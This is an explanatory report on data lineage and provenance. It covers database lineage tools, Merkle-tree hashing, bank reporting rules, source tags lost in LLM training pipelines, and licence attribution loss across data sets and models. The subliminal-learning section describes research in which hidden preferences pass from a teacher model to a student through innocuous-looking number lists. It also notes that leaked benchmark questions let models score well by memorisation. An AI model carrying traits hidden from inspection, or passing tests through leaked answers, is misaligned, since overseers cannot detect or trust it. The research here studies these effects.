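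Its own answer for the shop is that the change could affect one column in the first table and every column in the next two. One of the shop's queries keeps only rows that match completely in two tables, so a different page value could remove a whole row. The answer is correct but hardly narrows the search. The polygen model had a similar weakness because its lists of sources grew with every comparison.

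Presto's *From Tables to Transformations* (2026) describes the same distinction in Presto, a system for querying large data stores. Presto already analyses each query to run it, so it can send column lineage to OpenLineage without a separate parser. For the health office's query, it would label `stays.days` as a direct input to the total, used in an aggregation, and `stays.age` as an indirect input, used in a filter.

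Records of this kind are small if a system stores them sensibly. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) attaches column lineage to results that AI agents in different departments share. An agent may reuse a result only if its department may see every source column. For a typical join of two to four tables, the record takes 200 to 600 bytes, and checking it takes at most 13.82 microseconds. In the experiments, the check reduced the leak rate from between 18.8% and 25.5% to zero, but the share of results that agents could reuse fell by 13 to 14 percentage points. The rule treats an average of a restricted column like the column itself, even if the average would reveal nothing about any one person.

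Storing lineage inefficiently can make the records much larger. According to OpenLineage's *Column Level Lineage Dataset Facet*, the default setting for Apache Spark, a system that processes data on many computers at once, repeats every indirect input under every output column. A table with 100 output columns and five filter or join columns would need 500 entries for those inputs instead of five. The documentation calls this very inefficient and recommends a different setting.

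SQL parsers do not help with a step in Python or C#, so Yin and colleagues tested 12 language models on their Microsoft scripts. People had worked out the correct lineage of 1,700 columns by hand, and a model scored zero for a column unless it named exactly the right source columns. Larger models did better, and an open model with 32 billion parameters, shown one example of step-by-step reasoning, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT models did with standard prompts. The test dates from August 2025, so current models may do better. Lineage from a language model is still an inference about the code, and a wrong entry looks like a right one, as with SQLLineage.

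### Rows

To find out which records went into a result, a system has to track them while the query runs. Psallidas and Wu (2018) built Smoke, a database engine that does this as part of its normal work. To calculate totals by region, an engine already has to assign each record to a group. Smoke saves the record's position as it does this, so for the health office's query it would save the lists "north: 2, 4" and "south: 5, 6". It can also list the results that each record went into.

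Recording lineage this way added at most 22% to the running time of four TPC-H business queries. Rewriting the queries to carry the lineage along added up to 22 times as much overhead. In a separate test, recording lineage slowed joins more: matching records by a key took 41% longer on average. Much of that slowdown came from lists that outgrew the memory set aside for them, and it fell to 23% when Smoke was given the list sizes in advance. Psallidas and Wu ran these tests on a single computer with all the data in memory.

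Titian similarly records lineage for Spark. According to *Fast Capture of Cell-Level Provenance in Numpy* (2025), it keeps the lineage in Spark's own distributed memory and writes to disk selectively. In a word-count test, jobs with Titian took at most 1.67 times as long as ordinary Spark jobs. Newt, an older system that sent its lineage to a separate database, took 29 times as long on 50 gigabytes and could not finish the job on more than 80 gigabytes.

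Titian's lineage records were usually up to 30% of the size of the input, but they reached about half when counting words in large datasets, so 500 gigabytes of text would produce about 250 gigabytes of lineage. Tracing one word's total back to the text took at most 18 seconds.

Tracking lineage slows aggregation queries especially, because each result has so many inputs. *Data Flow Control* (2026) tested ways of enforcing rules about how a query may use data. One method recorded row lineage in the DuckDB database and checked it afterwards. This slowed queries with few results and many contributing records by 300% to 700%, because the system had to match a huge list of lineage entries against the original tables. Building the rule into the query itself added almost no time for all but one of the test queries. An organisation that knows in advance what it needs to check may therefore not need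 to store the lineage at all.

Such long lists are also of limited use to a reader. One TPC-H report has four lines, and the complete row lineage of the largest would list 48% of the records in the main table. Psallidas and Wu observe that people rarely want the whole list and usually filter or summarise it, for example by month. Looking up a small group in Smoke's lists could be up to 100,000 times faster than searching the table, but this advantage disappeared for very large groups.

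### Where capture fails

Lineage tools often miss what happens inside functions that users write themselves. If a query contains `risk_score(age, days)`, a parser can record that two columns went in and a score came out, but not whether the function ignored the age or also looked something up on a website. If a function takes a whole table and returns another, a row-level system that cannot inspect the function must treat every output row as dependent on every input row. Some tools instead attach a label to every value and carry the labels through the calculation, as *Fast Capture of Cell-Level Provenance in Numpy* does for numerical work in Python. This avoids having to describe each operation, but it requires a label for every cell.

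Obuchowski and colleagues list several cases that OpenLineage cannot currently express, including data that one job passes to another in memory without saving it as a table. Coverage also depends on the tools in use. Apache Airflow's *Implementing OpenLineage in Operators* explains that a developer has to add a method to a pipeline step, or write a separate extractor for it, before Airflow, a program that schedules pipelines, can report the step's lineage. In one list of supported systems, OpenLineage has column lineage for four data sources but only data-set lineage for a fifth, Google's Bigtable.

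Spreadsheets create a longer gap. Suppose the analyst exports the regional totals, corrects one by hand and emails the file to a colleague, who uploads it to another database. The first system records an export and the second records an upload, but nothing connects the two records and neither includes the correction.

Even two automatic systems may fail to connect if they use different identifiers. OpenLineage names a data set after its physical location, so moving `stays` to a new server gives it a new name. Unless someone links the two names, the graph will show one table that stops and another with no earlier history. *Gypscie* (Porto, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each data set and model an identifier that does not depend on where it is stored. The system covers only what people register, and they also have to decide whether one data set is a version of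 another.

Overwriting a table can make its lineage misleading. Smoke identifies a record by its position in the table. If the office replaced `stays` with next month's data, "north: 2, 4" would point to two other patients. OpenLineage can record the table's version number, but only if the storage system creates one.

Deleted logs cause a similar problem for columns. Zhang and colleagues designed LINEAGEX for engineers who can see the query log but not the database. If the log no longer contains the query that created a table, it is again unclear which columns `SELECT *` returns from that table.

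It is hard to say how often these failures happen in practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of ways to monitor and document machine-learning systems, including their data. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic working conditions.

### Hashes and Merkle trees

A lineage record is data, so someone could alter it. A content hash, which is a fixed-length code calculated from a file, makes alterations detectable because changing even one character gives a different code. With a good hash function, nobody can find a second file with the same code in a realistic amount of time.

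A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, combines many hashes into one. The health office could hash its six records to get h₁ to h₆, then hash the results again for each clinic, and finally combine the three clinics:

```
a = hash(h1, h2)
b = hash(h3, h4)
c = hash(h5, h6)
root = hash(a, b, c)
```

If the office publishes the root, clinic B can later prove that record 3 was in the table by showing the record together with h₄, a and c. Anyone can recalculate the root from these. The proof does not show the other five records. In most Merkle trees, which combine hashes in pairs, a proof for one record among a million needs only about 20 hashes.

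Short records need extra protection. There are only about 44,000 combinations of an age up to 120 and a stay of up to a year, so a computer could quickly find the contents of record 4 by hashing each one and comparing the result with h₄. The usual remedy is to add a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

The root shows that a record has not changed since the office published the root. The published root has to be stored where the office cannot alter it, because otherwise the office could change a record and calculate a new root. But if a clerk at clinic B entered 4 days for a patient who stayed 40, the wrong record still has a valid hash. The root also does not show whether clinic B left out a patient or copied its records from another hospital.

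Hashes can also help an auditor check a calculation. If the office stores hashes of the table, the program and the average, the auditor can run the same program on the same table and compare the hash of the result with the stored hash of the average. But the auditor needs the original table, since no one can reconstruct the records from their hashes.

A hash can reveal changes only in the data it covers. For model evaluation, a function in MLflow's source code hashes the number of rows and the contents of the first five and last five. In a table of a million rows, someone could change the other 999,990 without changing the hash. The function also treats any cell that contains a list as empty, apparently because of a programming mistake. It uses MD5, an old hash function that lets people deliberately create two different files with the same hash, and the source code marks this use as not for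 security. Such a hash is convenient for telling data sets apart, but it would be weak evidence in a dispute.

### Facebook's memo and Meta's reply

*Facebook Doesn't Know What It Does With Your Data, Or Where It Goes*, by Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai, published by Motherboard in April 2022, reported on a leaked document that privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising business had written the year before. The engineers were worried about new laws restricting the purposes for which a company may use personal data. They wrote that they could not adequately control or explain how their systems used data. The company therefore could not confidently promise that "we will not use X data for Y purpose".

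They compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake. The ink was already a mixture of data from Facebook's own services, data from other companies and sensitive data, and nobody could put it back in the bottle. A company spokesperson replied that the document did not describe Facebook's extensive privacy controls, so it did not show that the company was breaking the law.

*How Meta discovers data flows via lineage at scale*, an engineering article published by Meta in January 2025, describes a lineage system that combines several of the methods above. The system analyses program code and the queries in the company's data warehouse. It also monitors some programs as they run and looks for matching values in their input and output. Meta's example is the religion that a user enters in a Facebook Dating profile, which engineers need to follow through logs and tables so that they can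 restrict its use.

Comparing values is a good way to find copied data, even when the data has passed through code that nobody has analysed. Comparison alone would not trace an aggregate to its sources, because a count of users by religion, for example, need not contain any value from a particular profile. The system would have to find that connection in the query.

The memo is strong evidence that a rich company with skilled engineers can lose track of its data. But it was one team's argument for more investment, and Facebook's size and open internal systems were unusual, so it does not show that a firm with one well-kept database has the same problem. Meta's article shows that a company can add lineage to its existing systems. But the article is the company's account of its own work, and it cannot show how many data flows the lineage system still misses.

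### Banks and BCBS 239

Banks have had a formal duty to aggregate data accurately for longer than most organisations. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, many banks could not quickly add up how much they stood to lose if a particular borrower or market failed. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, responded in January 2013 with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, usually called BCBS 239. It has 11 principles for banks and three for their supervisors.

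The principles call for banks to aggregate risk data largely automatically to reduce errors. A bank that relies on spreadsheets and manual work should have controls to compensate. The largest international banks had until January 2016 to comply. The European Central Bank was more specific about lineage in its 2024 guide to risk data aggregation, asking banks to keep complete and current lineage for individual data attributes, roughly the column level.

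Progress has been slow, even at banks with large budgets and regular checks by supervisors. In November 2023, almost eight years after the deadline, the Basel Committee reported that only two of the 31 banks it assessed fully complied with all the principles. No single principle had full compliance from every bank.

The principles also cover management, speed and the quality of reports, so a bank could fall short of them even if its lineage was good. The result therefore does not mean that the 29 banks had no usable lineage. Many big banks also have to connect old computer systems, often from several companies that merged, a task a younger organisation would not face. The findings are still better evidence than the Facebook memo of how common such difficulties are, because they cover a whole group of institutions and come from their supervisors. They suggest that a legal duty and ten years'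 notice are not enough to produce reliable records of how an organisation arrived at its totals.

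## Identifying the source of copied, rewritten and generated data

It is often unclear what counts as the source of text from the web, whereas a bank that has lost the lineage of a figure can usually still name the systems it might have come from. The same article may be on a dozen sites, a data set may consist of rewritten parts of older ones, and a language model may have written the text. A source tag can therefore correctly name the place where a program found an item but omit who or what produced it.

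### From a web page to a training batch

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes its Olmo language models and their training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how Ai2 built a recent training set, so readers can check whether each step could preserve a source tag.

The web pages come from Common Crawl, an organisation that repeatedly copies a large part of the public web. It records each page's web address and time of capture, so tagging is easy at this stage. Ai2 started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 of these crawls. A program then extracted the readable text from each page's code. This step can remove evidence of where a copied article came from, because some publishers put the address of the original only in the code.

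Filters then removed spam, adult sites, very short pages and text in languages other than English, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Filtering does not affect the tags of the documents that remain.

Deduplication, which removes copies and near copies of records, is the first step that usually destroys tags. Ai2 first removed exact copies, which left 12.8 billion documents, then near copies, which left 9.8 billion, and finally repeated passages, which left 9.7 billion. Together, these steps removed three in four of the filtered documents, along with the address and date of each.

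A preview of a sample of this collection on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data sets, shows that the remaining fields include the address and capture date of the copy that Ai2 kept, the number of exact duplicates, and the size of any group of near duplicates. No field lists the addresses of the other copies. One page, a guide to investigating local health bodies in England, had three exact duplicates, but a reader cannot tell whether they came from the same site or from three others. The record also contains a hash of the text, so someone could probably find the other copies by processing all 104 crawls again.

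Mixing determines how much of each collection goes into training. The final mix has about a third as many web documents as the pool, while repetition increased FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, from 34 billion to 152 billion tokens. Documents can keep their source tags through mixing, but a source's share of the training data differs from its share of the pool. The tags may also be ambiguous because FineMath is a selection from Common Crawl, so one page could be in the mix under both names.

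Some parts of the mix had already passed through several collections. A set of scientific papers came from Proof-Pile-2 and, before that, from RedPajama. *Dolma 3 Pool*, the download page for Ai2's collection, directs users to other repositories for such parts, so their provenance depends on records that other groups kept. For an older Ai2 collection, the machine-learning library TensorFlow provides an identifier, the text, a source and two dates for each document, but no separate field for a web address.

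The remaining steps turn documents into input for the model. A program splits the text into tokens and stores them as numbers in files. The function that indexes these files in *Source code for olmo_core.data.utils*, part of Ai2's OLMo-core training software, records only where each document starts and ends. Packing then joins the documents into one long stream. *MemMap Datasets*, the documentation for the Modalities training software, describes a packed file with a marker between documents and an index of their positions and lengths.

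Finally, the training program typically cuts the stream into pieces of equal length, shuffles them and feeds them to the model in batches. A piece can contain the end of a recipe and the beginning of a court judgment, so it may need two tags. In OLMo-core's *numpy dataset*, a piece must include its token numbers, but information about its source is optional.

Developers could still keep the source of every document through all of this, because each document remains a separate stretch of the stream. Building a training set is therefore a merge, and aggregation happens only when training combines the tokens into weights. Until then, a table linking positions in the stream to web addresses would be enough to identify each document's source, but developers who only want a working model have little reason to maintain one.

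### One article on three websites

Suppose a newspaper publishes an article on 1 March. A syndicator, which pays to republish it, puts it online on 2 March, and a scraper copies it without permission on 3 March. A crawler reaches the scraper's site on 4 March, the syndicator's on 6 March and the newspaper's on 9 March. The text is the same on all three sites. If there is one unit of credit for the article, the rule for handling copies determines who gets it:

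| Rule | Newspaper | Syndicator | Scraper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first copy found | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep the most recent copy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep all tags and divide the credit equally | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Trace the original | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the most recent copy credits the newspaper only by luck. If the crawler visits the scraper again on 12 March, the credit moves to the scraper, even though the text is the same. Ai2 used this rule for near copies of web pages. For *K2-V2* (2025), another open language model, the developers preferred documents from curated collections to documents from Common Crawl, and newer documents to older ones. One experiment in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a large collection of web text, kept a random copy of each repeated line. These are reasonable ways to choose training text, but nobody designed them to assign credit.

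The method of deduplication also determines how many copies there are to credit. FineWeb's developers removed near copies within each crawl but not between crawls, because wider deduplication did not improve their models. An article can therefore appear once for every crawl that captured it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of state media articles built from FineWeb data. The collection has 118 million articles with this method, and 58 million if only the latest version at each web address is kept. Almost all of the reduction is in English, which falls from 79 million to 21 million. Matching by address never credits the wrong site, but it leaves the three copies of the newspaper's article as three separate articles.

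When a row occurs in two tables, the polygen model keeps all the tags. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) show in *RefinedGAW* that this is practical for a fairly large collection. They processed 26 crawls of German academic websites and reduced 786 million extracted web pages to 111 million different texts. For each text, they kept the addresses, crawls and capture times of all its copies, and links to other versions from the same address.

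Most of the larger collections keep only counts, which do not identify the original source of a copied text. *FineWeb2* (2025) records how many documents were in each group of near copies, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) also stores the number of duplicates. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes saving the number of crawls and the number of domains in which a document appeared. Such counts are useful for training, since a widely copied text may be a good one, and *FineWeb2* used its counts to decide which documents to repeat.

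Even a complete list of tags doesn't determine how to divide credit among the sources. Equal shares reward copying, since a scraper with eight sites would get eight tenths of the credit. A provenance expression has a related limitation, because it treats the copies as independent. If *n*, *s* and *x* stand for the three copies, the article's formula is *n* + *s* + *x*, meaning that any one of them is enough to keep the article in the collection. Setting *n* to 0 correctly predicts that the article stays if the newspaper withdraws its page. But the other two copies would not exist if the newspaper had never published the article, and the crawl contains no information that would show this.

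Tracing the original comes closest to identifying the earliest known source, but it needs more evidence than the other rules. The capture times in this example are in the opposite order to the publication dates. A scraper can also remove the author's name and put a false date on the page. A syndication contract or an older archived copy would help, if someone can find one. The newspaper may not be the original source, because the article could have come from a news agency or repeated a company's press release.

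### Near copies and shared facts

In practice, the three copies would rarely be identical. The syndicator might write a new opening or shorten the article, so a program needs a threshold for how much text two documents must share to count as copies. The usual method, MinHash, compares short runs of words. If the runs are five words long, the similarity *s* of two documents is the number of distinct runs that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

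Comparing every pair of billions of documents would take too long, so MinHash calculates a set of hashes for each document. Each hash has a probability of *s* of being the same for both documents. FineWeb2's developers used 14 groups of eight hashes and treated two documents as near copies if all eight hashes in at least one group matched. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

A 500-word article has 496 runs of five words. If an editor replaces ten words, spaced well apart, 50 runs change. The two versions then share 446 of their 546 different runs, a similarity of 0.82, and the program has a 95% chance of matching them. If the editor replaces 20 words, the similarity falls to 0.66 and the chance of a match to about 42%. A scraped copy with one word in 25 changed would probably remain in the collection as a separate source, although a human reader would recognise it at once.

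Two texts can each be near copies of a third without being near copies of each other. A newspaper's version of a story may be close to both a news agency's report and a blog's version, while the report and the blog's version have too little in common to match. Whether a program groups those two together may then depend on whether the collection includes the newspaper's version.

Removing repeated passages can hide some of a passage's sources. Ai2's program looked for passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 words, that occurred more than once, and kept at least one copy of each. If five newspapers quoted the same long statement, it might remain in only one of their articles. All five articles would still have correct tags, but only the newspaper whose copy survived would be credited with the statement. The sample on Hugging Face has a field for the positions of removed text, but none for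 the location of the surviving copy.

Facts are even harder to trace, because people can state the same fact without sharing any wording. Suppose twelve differently worded web pages give the length of a river as 300 kilometres. The figures may come from separate measurements or all from one survey, in which case the twelve pages are only one piece of evidence. Deduplication would keep all twelve pages, and removing any one of them would leave the fact in the collection. A researcher could list the pages and look for the earliest known statement of the figure, but the survey might never have been online.

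### Data sets built from other data sets

After training a language model on web text, developers usually train it further on smaller sets of examples, such as questions with good answers. They seldom write these examples from scratch. Most are derived data sets, which people build by selecting, rewriting or generating from earlier ones. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, tried to reconstruct the ancestry of such data sets. They chose 83 popular ones and used a group of language models to trace each in four steps:

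1. One model reads the data set's description on Hugging Face and finds links to papers, blogs and code repositories, which other models then retrieve.
2. A third group of models looks for the data sets that went into it, ignoring any that its makers used only for testing or comparison. For each link they record the type of derivation, a level of confidence and the supporting evidence.
3. Another model combines different names for the same data set, and the system discards links in which the source is newer than the data set built from it. People check links with low confidence.
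4. The system repeats the process for each source it has found, until it reaches data sets that have no listed ancestors or date from before 2020.

Starting from the 83 data sets, Li and colleagues built a graph of 430 data sets connected by 971 links. They then compared records to see how the hidden connections had affected the data. In 17 of the 83 data sets, more than 1% of the records exactly matched other records. The highest share was 46.48%, in a collection of instructions called open-instruct-v1. That collection includes an earlier data set, Self-Instruct, and also uses Alpaca, which derives from Self-Instruct.

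Li and colleagues found the duplicates in the data, but the explanation for them is less certain. A link between Alpaca and Self-Instruct could mean that Alpaca's makers copied records or that they generated new ones from old examples, and only copying would produce exact matches.

Unrecorded sources can also make tests of a model's ability unreliable. Omni-Math is a benchmark, or test set, of 4,406 olympiad-level math questions. The training set Caco-1.3M does not list Omni-Math as a source, but it contains 1,672 of the questions, or 37.95%. They came through two other data sets, DeepScaleR and Big-Math, which contain 79.48% and 57.97% of the benchmark. A model trained on Caco-1.3M could therefore do well on Omni-Math by remembering answers. The questions would make up only about 0.13% of the 1.3 million training records, so even a small source can greatly affect a particular result. The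 true overlap may be larger, because the check counted only exact matches, not reworded questions.

The graph comes from documentation, so it lacks any link that the makers of a data set forgot or concealed. If a description says only that a data set is "based on" another, the system may record the older one as included unchanged, which could mislead someone checking licences. Li and colleagues also list FineWeb as released in September 2021, although its developers described it in 2024. A wrong date like this can delete a real link, because the system removes sources that seem too new.

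*OpenDataArena* (2025), an earlier project from the same laboratory, traced 70 leading data sets with a similar method and found 411 data sets and 941 links. The two graphs are about the same size, but the average depth of ancestry for mathematical data sets is 5.18 steps in *OpenDataArena* and 2.92 in the later study. The averages for general data sets are 4.83 and 1.05, respectively. These averages may cover different groups, for example only the leading data sets in one study and every data set in the graph in the other, and they are not reliable general measures of how far training data is from its origin.

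Counting sources is equally uncertain. OpenDataArena reports that one data set, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, has 19 direct sources, and 435 when those are traced back to their own sources. The whole graph contains only 411 data sets, so the count presumably includes some sources once for each path that leads to them.

OpenDataArena also ranks data sets by training models on them and testing those models. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled came first in mathematics with two of the models. Li and colleagues later found that it contained 28.94% of Omni-Math, one of the nine mathematics benchmarks in the ranking. The ranking alone cannot rule out that leaked questions put the data set first, though the overlap does not prove that they did.

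### Text written by a model

Many derived data sets pair a question from an older source with a new answer written by a language model. The question and the answer need separate tags. The question may come from a mathematics competition, but the answer has at least three possible sources: the person who wrote the prompt, the model, and the people whose work was in the model's training data.

The best source to record depends on the case. If someone pastes a report into a prompt and asks for a summary, most of the content comes from the report, but if they ask for a poem about rain, most of it comes from the model. The training data contributed in both cases, but listing billions of documents as the source of every sentence would be as useless as the longest polygen lists. A practical record would list the model as the immediate source, along with its version, the full prompt and any supplied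 documents, and place the training data further back in the lineage.

Experiments on "subliminal learning", which Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, suggest that inspecting the text and removing anything unwanted cannot always replace such a record. The researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to favour a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything besides a list of numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then often named that animal as its favourite.

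van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians and chess moves. One student trained on output from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78% of its answers. The figure for a control student, trained on output from the same model without the instruction, was 0.06%. The effect varied widely, though. It was weaker in a second model and almost absent in a third, and some students named the teacher's animal less often than the control did.

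Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually disappeared when the student's opening instructions in the test differed from those in training. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with matching instructions and in 0.9% with different ones.

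Later experiments support the finding that transfer is sensitive to training conditions, but not the claim that it requires LoRA. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats. The student named cats 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA addition and 3% of the time when they trained all the weights. They found that training all the weights can also transfer a preference, but only with far more data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) observed transfer without LoRA in a small model.

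Similarity between teacher and student matters more. When Tang and colleagues used the same small model for both, 97% of the students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median increase of less than one point. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters passed some of this ability to a student of the same model through answers to unrelated questions. A student from a different model family showed no measurable gain, scoring 9.5% while its control scored 9.3%.

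The signal may be simple in some cases. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in one family of small models, but only 5% to 36% in another family. A person checking the lists would see nothing about animals in either case.

A tag that names only the generating model is therefore not enough. Lists from a teacher told to favour owls and lists from the same model without that instruction would have the same tag, but could affect a student differently. The record has to include the instruction, which does not appear in the lists. The teacher's training data can also matter. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference by training them on documents that stated it, and students learned from the teachers' probabilities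 for the next token. Teachers trained on documents with the statements at the beginning had about the same preference as teachers trained with them at the end, but passed on much less of it.

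## Data-set labels, licences and disclosure laws

Facts such as a teacher model's instructions usually go in the description that accompanies a data set. These descriptions are the most common kind of provenance record and also the coarsest, since one page may cover millions of items from thousands of sources.

### What a description contains

A data-set description written for people is usually called a datasheet or data card. The best-known template, *Datasheets for Datasets* by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, has seven headings: motivation, composition, collection process, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. A datasheet for the health office's six patient records would explain why the office collected them, what each column means, how the clinics counted a day in hospital and whether anyone removed incomplete records. It would also state the terms on which others can use the table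 and whom to contact about mistakes.

Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Data Provenance Initiative* that a developer who trains a model on many data sets cannot easily combine their datasheets into one readable account, even if each datasheet is thorough, which is rare. They wrote a program that produces a summary, called a Data Provenance Card, from a database of facts about each data set.

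That only works if programs can read the facts. Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, records a data set's name, creators and licence in machine-readable form. It also describes the files and columns, so that a program can load the data as well as describe it. The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published a standard the same year with fields under three headings: source, provenance and use. The fields for use include the licence, the intended purpose and the location of any consent documents, and Clinic B's terms would be recorded in them.

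Apache Sourcelume, a newer project of the Apache Software Foundation, has a format for recording a data set's origin, licence and chain of custody, and a registry that gives each record a permanent identifier. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes a second kind of record, for models. The developer lists the data sets that went into a model, with the number of tokens from each and its share of the total, and marks the list as complete, partial or undisclosed.

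The token counts are useful because most descriptions name the data sets without the amounts. They do not measure influence, though. A list of shares would put the leaked Omni-Math questions near the bottom, however much they affected a model's test scores. Sourcelume also does not certify that a record is true. Its developers tested the data-set format on a Danish text collection by copying facts from tables in the collection makers' own report, so any mistake in the report would now be in the registry too. The registry does let other people find the claim and compare it with other evidence.

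In October 2026, NISO, an American standards body for libraries and publishers, announced a 12-month pilot to develop a minimal set of provenance fields for AI systems (NISO, 2026). Publishers and librarians have long judged an article's value partly by how many people open it, but that count is a poorer measure when an AI system reads the article and the user never visits the site. The pilot covers systems that retrieve scholarly content to answer questions. Provenance is easier to keep in retrieval than in training, because a system that has just fetched an article can still pass on its identifier. The fields would not help publishers whose articles have already been used to train a model.

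### Empty fields and wrong entries

A format only provides a field, which someone then has to fill in correctly. Hugging Face has long had a field on each model's page for the data sets behind the model, but only 7.1% of models use it, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026). Popular models do better. A related study, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), started from 152,246 models that had at least one "like" or were ancestors of such a model. It linked 39,942 of them, about a quarter, to a named data set, including models whose only link came through an ancestor.

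Checking whether an entry is correct takes much more work. Mahari and colleagues, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, did this for licences. They audited 44 widely used collections containing 1,858 text data sets, which are used to fine-tune models after their initial training on web text. For each data set, annotators gathered every licence statement they could find on GitHub (a code-sharing site), Hugging Face and Papers with Code, and in the accompanying paper. They then looked for a licence that the makers had applied to the data itself, since a licence in a code repository may cover only the code. If a data set had several licences, the annotators recorded the strictest condition on commercial use, on crediting the source, and on whether anything derived from the data must have the same licence.

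The hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the data sets, and over 50% of licences were wrong, presumably counting only data sets for which a site listed one. On Hugging Face, 66% of the licences that Mahari and colleagues analysed were in a different category of permitted use from the one the data sets' makers had chosen, often a more permissive one.

Their search also reduced the share with no licence from 72% to 30%. The makers of more than half of the data sets listed without a licence had stated one somewhere, but nobody had copied it to the hosting site, so a careful search could recover it. The audit dates from 2023. *Don't Trust the Label* cites a later count in which 74.7% of all data sets on Hugging Face had no recognisable licence tag, but the two samples are too different to show a trend.

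In this audit, a licence label is "wrong" if it differs from what the data set's makers stated, but the makers may have had no right to license the text. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the very permissive MIT licence. Anyone who checked the listed licence against the label on the collection would have found that they matched. Its books later featured in the dispute behind *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

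### Notices that get lost

The two most common permissive licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost any use, but people who pass on copies must include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. A notice names the rights holder, so it works as a source tag that people are legally required to keep.

In *Permissive-Washing*, Jewitt and colleagues tested whether such notices survive from data set to model to finished application. They followed the links declared on model pages, then searched GitHub for Python programs that mention each model and analysed the code to confirm that it loads the model. After they dropped applications without a "star" from another user, they had 124,278 chains of data set, model and application. They audited the notices in the 28,724 chains in which all three had a permissive label.

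A scanning program found that only 2.3% of the 1,015 data sets and 3.2% of the 4,077 models had both the licence text and a copyright notice to pass on, compared with 74.2% of the 16,408 applications. Many programmers in this community therefore know how to document a licence, but they do it for code on GitHub and mostly not for data on Hugging Face, where an uploader can choose a licence from a menu without adding the licence file.

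Of the models trained on fully documented data sets, 27.59% kept the data set's notice. Only about 23 of the 1,015 data sets (2.3%) were fully documented, and the percentage is consistent with 16 of 58 models, so a few different decisions would have changed it substantially. Of the applications that used a fully documented model, 5.75% kept the model's notice.

These numbers measure lost attribution. They do not show how often anyone broke the law, for several reasons:

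- The conditions of the MIT licence apply to copies and substantial portions of a work. Many of the applications may contain only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face, in which case the application's author has not distributed a copy.
- Whether a model's weights contain a copy of the training data is a matter of dispute, and the answer may differ between models.
- In the United States, a use that counts as fair use needs no licence. Courts decide this case by case, and two decisions in 2025, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, went different ways.
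- The rights holder may have given permission separately.

Jewitt and colleagues regard the law on applications as more settled than the law on training, because a model in an application works like any other software component and courts have enforced the conditions of open-source licences. But they write only that use without the notices is "potentially" outside the licence. They conclude more firmly that the notices let a developer show permission, and that a developer who has only a label may have to rely on fair use or go back and ask for permission.

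### Licences that change along the way

A notice can disappear while the label stays correct, but the label can also change when records are merged. Suppose clinics A and C let anyone use their records, while clinic B forbids commercial use. The health office merges the records and publishes the table with a single licence field. If the office enters "MIT", the label omits clinic B's restriction, although the Clinic column still names clinic B on two rows. To keep the restriction, the office would have to record a licence for each row or apply the strictest licence to the whole table.

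*Don't Trust the Label*, by Jewitt and colleagues, sorted licences into categories by their obligations and compared the categories at the start and end of 232,270 chains of data sets, models and applications. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one data set, model or application had no known licence. Developers usually chose a definite licence for a model even when the data set had none, as happened in 88.8% of the chains that began with an unlicensed data set. For example, ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of pictures, has no declared licence on Hugging Face, but 208 of the 243 models listed as trained on it have one.

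The other 87,639 chains had a known licence at every stage, and 37.5% lost at least one licence category along the way. Share-alike licences, which require derived works to have the same terms, were on the data set in 15,678 chains and still on the application in 739 (4.7%). The survival rate was below 7% for every licence category with substantial obligations, but 95.1% for permissive licences.

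Permissive licences can match at both ends of a chain by coincidence, because most people who publish an application choose a permissive licence anyway. The high figure for these licences therefore does not show that developers were careful with them. The previous audit found that the licence notices had nearly always been lost, which leaves the word "MIT" without the name of whoever granted the permission.

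A changed label, like a missing notice, does not prove a breach. A share-alike condition applies to a model only if the model legally derives from the data, and whether it does is unsettled. The count also treats every chain equally, so a few popular data sets have a large effect on it. Wikipedia begins 4,849 chains, and its licence categories are kept to the end of only 86. Both audits can follow only models whose developers declared their training data. Most developers do not declare it, and nobody knows whether they handle licences better or worse.

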